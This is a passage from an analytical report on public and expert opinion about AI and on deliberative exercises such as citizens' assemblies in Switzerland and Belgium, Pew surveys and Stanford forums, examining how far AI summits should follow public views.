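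The students had one close link to power, since Bouverot chaired the board of the ENS. Frédéric Worms, its director, told them in the opening session that experts and policymakers would share their work and carry it forward. ENS-PSL's *AI in the city* describes the assembly as a pilot, and its organisers used it to launch a Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance. But the students finished their plan as the summit closed, much as the People's Panel had presented its conclusions the day after Bletchley. They also came from the ENS and other institutions of its parent university, one of the most selective in France, so their views can't represent those of young people in general, let alone the country. The sponsors of the wider event at the ENS included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

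The meeting on 7 February at which Dauchez and Chappaz spoke was open to a wider range of people. The French Digital Council held it with the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, a constitutional assembly that represents civil society. The organisers treated speakers and audience as equals, and asked translators, tax officials' representatives and others to describe how AI was already affecting their work. One speaker, Martine D., was a citizen whom the assembly had chosen by lottery for its temporary committee on AI. She said it was normal to feel some apprehension about such a complex subject, and that hearing from people in the field had taught her a lot. She had been able to question witnesses over a longer period, which the 11,661 participants in the online consultation could not do.

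The next day, researchers and practitioners met in Paris for the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), which Connected by Data, the group behind the People's Panel, helped to organise. An online session had taken place on 30 January. The organisers wanted to show how the public can take part in developing and governing AI, and "what can go wrong" (Davies, 2025, *Participatory AI Research & Practice Symposium*). The subjects included resistance to AI, which set the symposium apart from consultations that ask only how to make AI useful.

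PAIRS (2025) was an independent, unofficial side event, so it had no formal way to put anything before ministers. The results of the consultations, however, were included in the official programme, at a side event for civil society on 11 February, the last day of the summit.

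## Where the public and AI experts agree and differ

In Paris, Bommelaer de Leusse was pleased that citizens and experts agreed on most things, but the organisers had consulted the two groups separately and in different ways. Several research teams have made a fairer comparison by asking both groups the same questions. The public and experts disagree most about how much good AI will do. Their views are closer on several of its dangers and hardly differ on regulation.

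### An American comparison

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys by the Pew Research Center. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from its randomly recruited panel. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew drew the experts from lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, and asked each person to confirm that their work or research related to AI. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so some of the experts may never have built a model. Nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the whole profession, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers, which represent only those who replied.

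| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
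| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The experts were more optimistic than the public about some issues, but not about elections. According to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 61% of experts expected AI to harm American elections, compared with 50% of the public. Few people in either group thought AI would make humans happier.

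The Pew Research Center (2025) found that a third of the public did not know whether AI would benefit or harm them, and 26% did not know how much control they wanted over it, compared with 4% of experts.

Public concern about AI has hardly changed since 2024, when 51% were more concerned than excited. The Pew Research Center put the figure at 52% in June 2026. Expert opinion may have changed more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts on a panel have since revised their forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive.

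### What researchers worry about

Public Voices in AI, the British programme that took advice from former members of the People's Panel, also surveyed AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies from people working in 92 countries. The team had emailed 99,516 researchers with recent AI papers in the summer of 2024. One team member, Jack Stilgoe, was among the experts the People's Panel had questioned. The public's answers came from British surveys in 2023, mainly the one by the ONS, so small differences between the public and the researchers mean little.

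The team had expected researchers to think very differently from the public, and their views on AI's benefits did differ widely. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

Researchers most often chose the same three harms as the public did in the ONS survey: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, which summarises an article in *Nature*, reports that 77% of researchers chose misinformation and 65% chose the use of personal data.

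O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most. Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

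That goes beyond what the survey shows, because a researcher whose greatest worry is fraud may also worry a lot about extinction. The percentage also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these total at most 10.4%, since some answers fell into more than one category. That is about the same as malicious use. Misuse and malicious use together total up to about 20%, so extreme risks would still not come first.

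The researchers had a fairly low opinion of the public's understanding. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, describes a tendency among them towards a "deficit model", the belief that people mistrust a technology because they don't know enough about it. They wanted the public involved once there is a system to use, not when someone decides what to build. Only about four of the 3,718 people who wrote down their greatest worry mentioned a lack of public involvement, whereas the People's Panel had devoted four of its seven recommendations to it.

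People who work on AI were more negative about it in a much smaller survey. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, recruited through email lists, social media and a website where people exchange surveys. It found that 46% of the practitioners and 83% of the public thought AI's present effect on society was negative. Only 15% of Pew's experts expected a negative effect on the United States. The questions differed and the smaller survey relied on volunteers, but the public was more negative than the experts in both studies.

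### Facts, values and exposure

People can disagree about AI because they expect different outcomes, judge the same outcome differently, or would bear unequal shares of the harm. A summit host would need to know which of these reasons explains a disagreement before trying to resolve it.

Truck driving is a good example of a disagreement over facts, because the number of drivers can eventually be counted. In Pew's surveys, 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce that number over the next 20 years. For cashiers, 73% of each group expected fewer jobs.

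The Forecasting Research Institute built its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to measure disagreements of this kind. In one round, LEAP (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts, 58 people with a record of accurate forecasting, and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included economists and think tank staff as well as computer scientists. The answers to many of the questions will be known by set dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

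The public expected less change in trucks and working hours than the experts did, but was more likely to expect the worst outcomes. In Pew's surveys, 35% of the public thought AI was likely to cause major harm to humans, compared with 20% of experts.

Differences in values are harder to measure, but *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) estimates them. The participants were 1,100 Germans from a survey panel and 119 academic experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant read 15 short descriptions, chosen at random from a set of 71, of things that AI might do or cause within ten years. They rated how likely, how risky and how useful each development was, and how good or bad it was overall.

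On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated AI's risk at +35 on average, and experts rated it at +19. The public rated its usefulness at −5 on average, and experts rated it at +15. The published test statistics imply moderate gaps of about 0.5 standard deviations for risk and 0.6 for usefulness. If the ratings follow a normal curve, about three in ten members of the public saw less risk in AI than the average expert did.

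Brauner and colleagues then estimated how a person's ratings of risk (R) and benefit (B) went together with that person's overall judgement (V):

experts: V = −10.1 − 0.195R + 0.623B

public: V = −3.6 − 0.361R + 0.703B

If experts and the public both came to see AI as 20 points riskier but no less useful, the experts' overall judgement would fall by about 4 points and the public's by about 7. This is a difference in values, since the public gives the same amount of risk nearly twice as much weight.

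The difference in how the public and experts weigh risk and benefit explains almost none of the gap between their overall judgements of AI. The public's average judgement was −20 and the experts' was −4. Putting the public's ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives −10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2), or about −20. Experts who saw as much risk and as little benefit in AI as the public does would probably judge it just as harshly. The two groups mainly disagree about what AI will bring. But calling AI "risky" or "useful" is partly a value judgement. A person might call an AI judge useless because they think only a human should pass sentence, however accurate the machine is.

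The experts are also less exposed to some of the harms. Most of those in Pew's survey expected cashiers and truck drivers to lose work, but they could expect this without expecting to lose their own jobs. Only a quarter were highly concerned about job losses, and three quarters expected to benefit personally. Lower exposure probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because about half or more of the experts also expected fewer jobs for software engineers, and some of them must do that work. The experts also had more experience of AI's benefits. Nearly all had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public, and those who had were almost twice as likely as users among the public to have found it very helpful.

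Male and female experts also differ, and a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain why. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that 63% of male experts but 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. It also reports that 50% of the men and 27% of the women thought the designers of AI took women's views into account at least somewhat well. Women who expect AI to treat them unfairly have more reason to worry about it, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry.

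The same problem affects comparisons that treat the public as a single group. Public Voices in AI reviewed more than 300 studies from around the world, partly to see whose views the evidence leaves out. According to UKAIRS, the programme also funded work led by the Migrants' Rights Network and the Workers' Observatory, whose project dealt with platform workers. A national average can hide the opinions of such groups even when the sample is perfect.

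### Should summits follow public opinion?

One objection is that people fear AI because they don't understand it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) quotes Peter Kyle, who said as Britain's technology secretary that in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation". Kyle thought the government's task was to inspire confidence, though he did not want to ignore the public. Sunak's argument about secret intelligence before Bletchley is different because it implies that even a calm and well-read public would lack the necessary evidence.

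The Ada Lovelace Institute takes the opposite position. It was founded on the principle that nobody can make legitimate decisions about AI without the views and experiences of the people most affected, and it applied this principle to the Bletchley summit. Roshni Modhvadia, who worked on its national survey, told Communications of the ACM that people have nuanced views that "do not rely on having knowledge of the technical detail". O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to focus on risks that already clearly concern the public and spend less time speculating about future ones.

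Some evidence supports Kyle's view. Hoes and Gilardi found that five headlines were enough to change how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe. In the German study, members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), and this tendency was weaker among experts (−0.30). Perhaps many people answer every question about AI based on one general feeling about it.

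But the Germans also made distinctions that a general feeling can't explain. Across the 71 developments, the public's and the experts' estimates of likelihood had a correlation of 0.73, so the two groups largely agreed on which were more likely. Researchers and the public also gave similar forecasts in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), where the median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. Brauner and colleagues also cite research in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, which fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's earlier review.

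Sunak's argument is better, though it does not support deferring to AI experts in general. The public rates catastrophe as more likely than experts do, contrary to the common assumption that a public agenda would neglect it. Pew found this gap for major harm, and Brauner and colleagues found that the German public gave higher odds than experts did to AI destroying humanity or escaping human control. A summit that followed the average AI researcher's views might have spent less time on frontier risk than one that followed the public's.

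The average AI researcher is also not a specialist in the dangers Sunak had in mind. Someone who improves image recognition may know nothing about viruses. To assess these risks, a government needs the few people who have tested what the models can do and who understand weapons or computer security. Their estimates could be right even if most of their colleagues and most voters had never thought about the subject.

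Experts' disagreements also make it harder to leave decisions to them. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want rapid development. Someone must also decide who counts as an expert. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face criticised another large survey of researchers for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics.

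Technical knowledge is also not enough to decide how the gains from AI should be shared. Economists can estimate how much a tax on AI profits would raise, but they have no special authority to say who deserves the money. A large majority of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worried that some people would benefit from AI more than others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, some forecasters who expected no rise in life satisfaction gave the unequal distribution of wealth as a reason.

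These are good reasons to give the public a say, but they don't show that a summit should copy its agenda from an opinion poll. The Ada Lovelace Institute's principle concerns the people most affected, who may be a small minority. Only a third of Americans expected truck drivers to lose jobs, so a host who relied on that poll would have ranked drivers' jobs low on the agenda. If the experts are right, the drivers would have good reason to complain. A poll in the host country also leaves out people abroad, who could be harmed by the same risks, such as an engineered virus.

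Dividing the questions between specialists and the public would be more sensible. Specialists should estimate how much a model would help an amateur make a weapon, and whether a proposed test would detect it. The public should have a large say in how much of that risk is acceptable in return for faster medical research, and in who pays to retrain drivers. Where a popular fear rests on a factual mistake, the host can publish the evidence and explain why the subject has little time on the programme. But if people object because they would bear the losses while others profit, more information about how AI works will not address their objection.

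### Experts, the public and official policy

The public and AI experts largely agree on regulation. In Pew's surveys, majorities of both groups were more worried that the American government would do too little to regulate AI than too much, as were 55% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats. Six months later, Vance's speech in Paris warned against too much regulation.

Britain has a similar gap. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a November 2024 survey of 3,513 people from its randomly recruited panel. The research organisation ran the survey for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes as part of Public Voices in AI. Most respondents had experienced some harm from AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*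 (2025) reports that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% in 2023. The government was still following what UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government's hands off approach, survey finds* (2025) calls a "wait and see approach".

*Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025) reports that a later poll for the Ada Lovelace Institute found 89% support for an independent AI regulator. This is a more direct measure of demand for regulation than asking what would make people feel more comfortable. Nuala Polo, who works on British policy at the Institute, told TechRound that there was a "major misalignment" between what the public wanted and what the government was offering. Polo is hardly neutral, since the Institute has long argued for regulation, but the gap is too large to dismiss as an effect of how the question was worded.

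Many researchers would also accept limits on their own field. Two thirds of those surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Academic researchers were more likely than the British public to say that companies should need explicit permission to train models on someone's text or images (47% to 37%). But a quarter of the public didn't know, and among people with an opinion, about half of each group said permission should be needed. Loakman and Lin did find a large gap on a similar question, with 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public in favour of training on copyrighted work without consent, though majorities of both opposed it.

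AI experts at private companies trust the industry more than those at universities do. In Pew's survey, 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. A summit host that invites mainly company researchers will therefore hear a more trusting view of companies than the profession as a whole holds.

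Researchers may be more willing than politicians to see international bodies take the lead. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences and found that they had high trust in international and scientific organisations. Trust in national governments is much lower. In Pew's surveys, 53% of experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively.

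## Citizens' assemblies and global dialogues: what discussion adds to polls

People usually answer poll questions about AI within seconds, often without having discussed the subject much. Since 2024, universities, governments and companies have run several deliberative exercises on AI. The most useful for comparing polls with deliberation was in Switzerland, the host of the 2027 summit, because the organisers surveyed residents and then invited some of them to deliberate.

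### Seven thousand letters and forty members

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025 with researchers from the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in mini-publics, designed the process. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the results of the survey and the assembly.

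The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. A letter invited people aged 16 and over to fill in an online questionnaire, in which they could also volunteer for the assembly. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers by lottery, weighting each person's chances so that the group would roughly match the region's population in age, sex, education and political position.

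Among the volunteers, 49% had a degree, compared with 44% of all respondents. The lottery more than corrected for this, since 37.5% of the members had one. It did less to correct the underrepresentation of people on the right of the political scale, who made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of members (three people).

With 734 respondents, the survey has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, but nine in ten people invited never replied. EPFL thought the technical subject might have put off people who felt they knew little about AI.

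The members met over two weekends. On the first day, Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and the data, computing power and energy it needs, and two members of parliament discussed digital sovereignty and regulation. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. The members then worked in small groups and voted on what mattered most, leaving eight clusters of issues. They reduced these to five on the third day and wrote their proposals on the fourth, voting where they had to choose and checking the final wording. EPFL counts 20 proposals, but the English version of the report contains only 19.

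### The survey beside the proposals

The percentages in the table are for respondents who were very or extremely concerned.

| Subject | Survey | Closest proposal from the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious uses | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | A label for work that humans have made |
| Privacy and personal data | 65% | Courses on data protection and scams, for all ages |
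| AI that is too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | None, apart from a remark in the preamble |
| Job losses | 59% | Retraining, changes to unemployment insurance, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | An independent body to audit ethical practice |
| Dependency on AI and loss of human contact | Not asked | Help for people who become dependent, and more money for sport, culture and social life |

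EPFL also asked respondents to choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. According to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 68% chose data protection, 41% ethics and transparency, and 40% the prevention of uncontrolled AI. Preventing unemployment was chosen a quarter as often as data protection, which implies about 17% of respondents.

The assembly gave work much more prominence than the survey did. Work became one of the five issues, while data protection was grouped with ethics and cybercrime. The format exaggerates the contrast, because each issue got roughly the same number of proposals however much the members cared about it. Even so, a summit host who relied on the assembly would have given jobs about a fifth of the programme, rather than placing them near the bottom in line with the survey's priorities.

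In the survey, 90% of respondents agreed that AI systems should always tell people when they are dealing with a machine. When the members considered deepfakes, they instead wanted to certify what humans make, perhaps with a tamper-proof digital signature. A practical argument for this is that someone who makes a fake video to deceive people will not label it, whereas an honest illustrator has good reason to prove that a drawing is hers.

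The most striking difference is that no proposal deals with loss of control. If the members had resembled the respondents, about 25 of the 40 would have been highly concerned about uncontrollable AI, so chance can't explain the omission. The members come closest to the subject in the preamble, where they ask for limits on the ability of AI systems to decide autonomously and call AI a "good servant, bad master". They may have thought that Switzerland could do little about the most powerful foreign models. They also dropped one of the eight clusters as a separate theme, but EPFL does not say which one.

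The choice of speakers may be another reason, since EPFL names no speaker who specialises in loss of control. The same doubt applies to the People's Panel in London, which also left the subject out of its recommendations.

EPFL's list of six problems did not include dependency or loneliness, so respondents could not choose them as concerns. The members made dependency and loneliness one of their five issues and asked for more funding for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance.

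### Measured changes of opinion

In an exit survey of 39 members, EPFL found that they had on average become more favourable to AI, and that the change was statistically significant. Belgium's foreign ministry had measured bigger changes in the spring of 2024, when Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU Council. It invited 16,200 people, received 1,170 applications, and chose 60 members by lottery to meet in Brussels for three weekends. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *Une vision citoyenne sur l’intelligence artificielle au sein de l’Union européenne* (2024) gives their average answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

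| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I have confidence in AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Citizens chosen by lottery can develop a vision on complex subjects | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Confidence in the Belgian federal government | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |

These figures give some support to the French envoy Anne Bouverot's view that understanding AI reduces people's fear of it. So does the 2023 panel in London. Tennison and Davies recalled in *Let's give people power over AI* that fear was the main emotion at the start and later gave way to hope.

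But the Belgians remained demanding even as they became more trusting. The first of their nine messages to governments was that AI should help workers without replacing them, and they listed unemployment, lower pay and a later retirement age among the dangers. They suggested taxing robots to pay for training. They were also surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes as low-risk, and wanted them reclassified as high-risk. A minister who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the members no longer wanted protection.

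DemocracyNext, which promotes deliberative assemblies, counts more than 1,000 of them worldwide in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* and cites growing evidence that they build trust and reconnect people to political life. In Belgium, however, the members' trust in politics hardly changed, and they gained confidence in citizens' panels but not in the institutions that were supposed to listen to them.

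Neither EPFL nor the Belgian ministry had a control group, so some of the change could have come from the news, or from months of trying out chatbots at home. The usual solution is to survey a second group of people who don't take part, and to subtract their change from that of the participants:

effect of deliberation = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

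The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by the political scientist James Fishkin, makes this comparison using a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. For a forum on AI wearables, the lab brought together 319 Americans, while a control group completed only the two questionnaires (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

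Stanford worked with Meta on a larger forum in October 2024. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, and about 1,000 others formed the control group. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in several countries viewed AI more positively afterward. They became more likely to agree that AI agents make people more creative, and less likely to agree that agents that act on their own initiative are intrusive. But they also became less likely to believe that AI will make people feel less lonely. Participants still found some technical points difficult, such as why models produce false statements.

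Even a control group can't show whether people changed their minds because of the information or the discussion. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) used a method that could help separate the two. It briefed Americans on proposals for AI policy, showed them strong arguments for and against each one, and asked for their recommendations, without group discussion. If researchers asked the same questions in a deliberative poll, the difference between the results would show roughly what discussion adds.

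### Reasons, conditions and trade-offs

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that tries to bring public opinion into the development of AI, uses a much lighter method. It introduced its Global Dialogues, which are unrelated to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at the Paris summit in February 2025. CIP's *Global Dialogues* explains that participants spend 15 to 60 minutes online answering questions, writing down their own views and voting on those of others. This is closer to an elaborate survey than to an assembly, and CIP's published findings don't show whether anyone changed their mind during a session.

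The dialogues are still useful for finding out why people hold an opinion. In the ninth round, CIP asked 1,103 participants in 69 countries to assume that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans. Even then, 71% thought it should never set a criminal sentence, and 66% thought it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One of the most widely supported explanations was that humans should decide because humans live with the consequences. An ordinary poll would have shown only the opposition to AI judges, and a company might have responded by making its model more accurate, which would not have satisfied these people.

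In the same round, 77% said they would be more likely to take part in a local decision if an AI system sent them a report on how the decision would affect their household. Only 4% wanted AI to make community decisions for them, and only 8% wanted another person to, so their main objection was to losing their own say.

CIP's headline figures need to be read with more care. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Its *Democracy and AI* gives the same percentage for a different statement, that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their local representatives. In the ninth round, 37% agreed with a similar statement about elected representatives. Opinion may have changed, but differences in wording or in the samples are at least as likely an explanation.

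The index does support the Swiss members' concern about dependency. It reports that 67% of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month, and that 87% feared children could become emotionally dependent on it. Neither the British nor the French government made emotional dependence a main theme of its summit.

Deliberation can also show the conditions under which people would accept uses of AI they have doubts about. In November 2025, Stanford held an "Industry-Wide Forum" on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in the project. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask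 for approval before completing an action. The 2024 participants found agents that help with personal relationships more acceptable if the other person knew about it. A single percentage for or against AI agents would hide these conditions, which regulators and designers need to know.

The Belgian panel weighed AI's benefits against its environmental impact. Its members were alarmed by the energy and water that AI uses, and most thought the polluter should pay. But they accepted the environmental impact of medical AI because it could save lives, and concluded that a system's value to society mattered more than its footprint alone. One member opposed making the polluter pay, arguing that this would mainly penalise research and that it was hard to tell whether the developer or the user was the polluter.

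The Belgians admitted that they had no answer on economic power. They wanted several European AI companies instead of one champion, but didn't know how to stop foreign firms from buying them. They also asked how governments would pay for social security if fewer people worked, and proposed a new citizens' panel on the whole subject. In the Swiss survey, 27% answered "don't know" when asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, which made it the second most common answer. The Swiss assembly did offer an answer, by proposing a federal office for AI.

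### Who chooses the question and the experts

Organisers can influence an assembly's result before anyone votes. Salathé was the only expert EPFL names as speaking on both days of learning, and he helped to run the organisation behind the assembly. One of the final proposals is for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL as the first example of a recipient. The members may well have wanted this anyway, since 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. But a funding request that benefits the host would be more convincing if the members had also heard from someone who would spend the money differently.

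Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average, and the facilitators' at 10.1. These scores are good evidence that nobody pushed them towards an answer, but poor evidence that the selection of speakers was balanced, because members can't tell that an argument was left out if they have never heard it.

The Belgian organisers tried to solve this by letting the members choose the themes after seeing demonstrations of 15 uses of AI. A changing group of experts responded to what the members had said. This reduced the organisers' control over the agenda but did not remove outside interests. One of the seven people on the oversight committee worked for Microsoft, as did two of the speakers and advisers.

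Outside review is another safeguard. Stanford had non-profits and academics check the briefing material for its 2025 forum, and the Program for Public Consultation showed its whole text to experts on each side of the debate and revised it in response. Reviewers can correct a slanted paragraph, but they have less influence over which subject is discussed. In the 2024 forum with Meta, participants discussed how agents should interact with users and personalise their services, but whether companies should build such agents at all was not one of the two themes.

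### The people who decline

Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, examined three American exercises and concluded that people are ready and willing to take part in well-designed deliberation. But only about 7% of those invited in Belgium applied, and only 2.5% of those who received EPFL's letter volunteered. The Swiss members voted regularly in referendums, and EPFL described them as strongly engaged citizens.

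Good organisation can reduce the problem. The Belgian ministry sent half of its invitations to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, because they are less likely to volunteer. It paid each member €320, offered childcare, and provided hotel rooms for those who lived far away. All 60 members turned up and only three dropped out. People with a non-university higher qualification were still over-represented, at 32% instead of the intended 22%, but university graduates were not.

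Such measures can't reveal what the people who refused think about AI. EPFL was unusually well placed to address part of this problem because every volunteer had answered its questionnaire. It could have chosen members whose hopes and fears about AI matched those of all 734 respondents, but it balanced them by age, sex, education and politics instead. If organisers also balanced the lottery by attitudes to AI, critics would find it harder to dismiss the result as the opinion of enthusiasts.

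Global Dialogues have a bigger problem of this kind, and someone at CIP has measured it. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, divided the world's population into groups by country, sex and age, and compared each group's share of the population (q) with its share of the sample (p):

index = 1 − ½ × Σ|p − q|

A perfect match scores 1. The first seven rounds scored 0.34 on average, so 66% of the sample would have to move to other groups to match the world. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 people could reach only about 0.79, because there are thousands of groups to fill. The World Values Survey, a much larger study that uses probability samples, scored lower than these rounds because it covered fewer countries.

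Weighting can correct some of the imbalance, but it makes the results less precise. Hadfield calculated that a typical round of about 1,075 people was only as precise as a random sample of 189. By the usual formula, that raises the margin of error from 3 points to about 7. Weighting also cannot help where a group is missing altogether. After the ninth round, CIP warned that two thirds of participants were under 35 and that this was "not a nationally representative opinion poll". That description is more accurate than the "representative sample of the globe" in its index.

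### Speaking for people who were not there

Even a perfectly chosen assembly leaves out almost everyone. This is central to the political philosopher Cristina Lafont's case against giving power to citizens' assemblies and other mini-publics in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that members stop resembling the population once they have learned enough to change their minds, so giving them power would require everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose and may disagree with.

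The Belgian panel illustrates Lafont's worry. By April its members had almost stopped seeing AI as a threat to employment, but other Belgians had not spent three weekends with experts. If the panel had been able to abolish a retraining fund because its members were less worried, workers who were still afraid would have had good reason to object. Lafont still sees a use for mini-publics in starting a wider debate, for example by showing voters where informed opinion differs from current policy.

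Hélène Landemore, who helped start the student assembly in Paris, is much more willing to give such groups authority. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she points out that elections also put a small number of people in charge, who tend to be richer and better connected than their voters. A lottery gives everybody an equal chance of serving and brings together people with more varied experience. The rest of the public can keep some control through petitions and referendums.

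Landemore is right to compare assemblies with real parliaments rather than with an ideal democracy. Assemblies compare even better with AI summits, where no electorate chose the company executives in the room. But the equal chance of being selected is only nominal if 97.5% of the people invited do not volunteer, and voters cannot remove assembly members at the next election, as they can members of parliament. Both writers could accept an assembly that puts questions to a summit and requires ministers to answer in public, because nobody would have to obey it.

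Others hope to answer the objection by having far more people deliberate. *Deliberation Day*, a proposal by Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, would have had a whole country meet in small groups before a national election, at enormous expense. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* considers whether an AI moderator could make mass participation more realistic. Stanford already uses an AI-assisted platform for its online forums. However, people who distrust AI might stay away from a discussion that it moderates, and an exercise about AI needs to include their views.

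Tennison and Davies would prefer many small discussions to one enormous one. They argue that most decisions about AI depend on the place and the people, so a school or a hospital should talk to the people a particular system will affect. Kathy Peach of the British innovation foundation Nesta describes an exercise of this kind, in which more than 100 members of the public judged specific AI tools for public services, including one that helps social workers take notes. A group can give useful advice about such a tool in an afternoon, but local discussions cannot replace an agreement between governments on how to test frontier models.

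### Who received the results

A company or government that pays for a public discussion can take credit for listening without acting on what it hears. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes what participants wanted and calls public consultation "an important step", but mentions no product or policy that Meta changed as a result. The findings suited the companies fairly well, since participants accepted agents as long as they came with controls. An outsider can't tell whether Meta would have published the results as readily if participants had rejected agents.

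CIP says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes, among others, used Global Dialogues to check their assumptions and decide what to evaluate, but it doesn't identify a particular test that exists because of the dialogues. For earlier exercises, it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute to be "committed audiences", which promised beforehand to take the public's views into account. That is better than just sending out a report, but it is hard to tell whether such a promise has been kept. An obligation to reply to each proposal in writing by a fixed date would be easier to check.

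A deliberation's influence is easier to trace when its question is precise. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how Stanford asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado to discuss the contents of Colorado's law on AI in decisions about work, health care and housing. The deliberation took place in October 2025, with control groups of 273 and 67. The law had not yet taken effect, and Government Technology later reported that a working group in the state had agreed on a framework for changing it. No link between the deliberation and the framework is known, but researchers can compare the participants' views with the amendments line by line.

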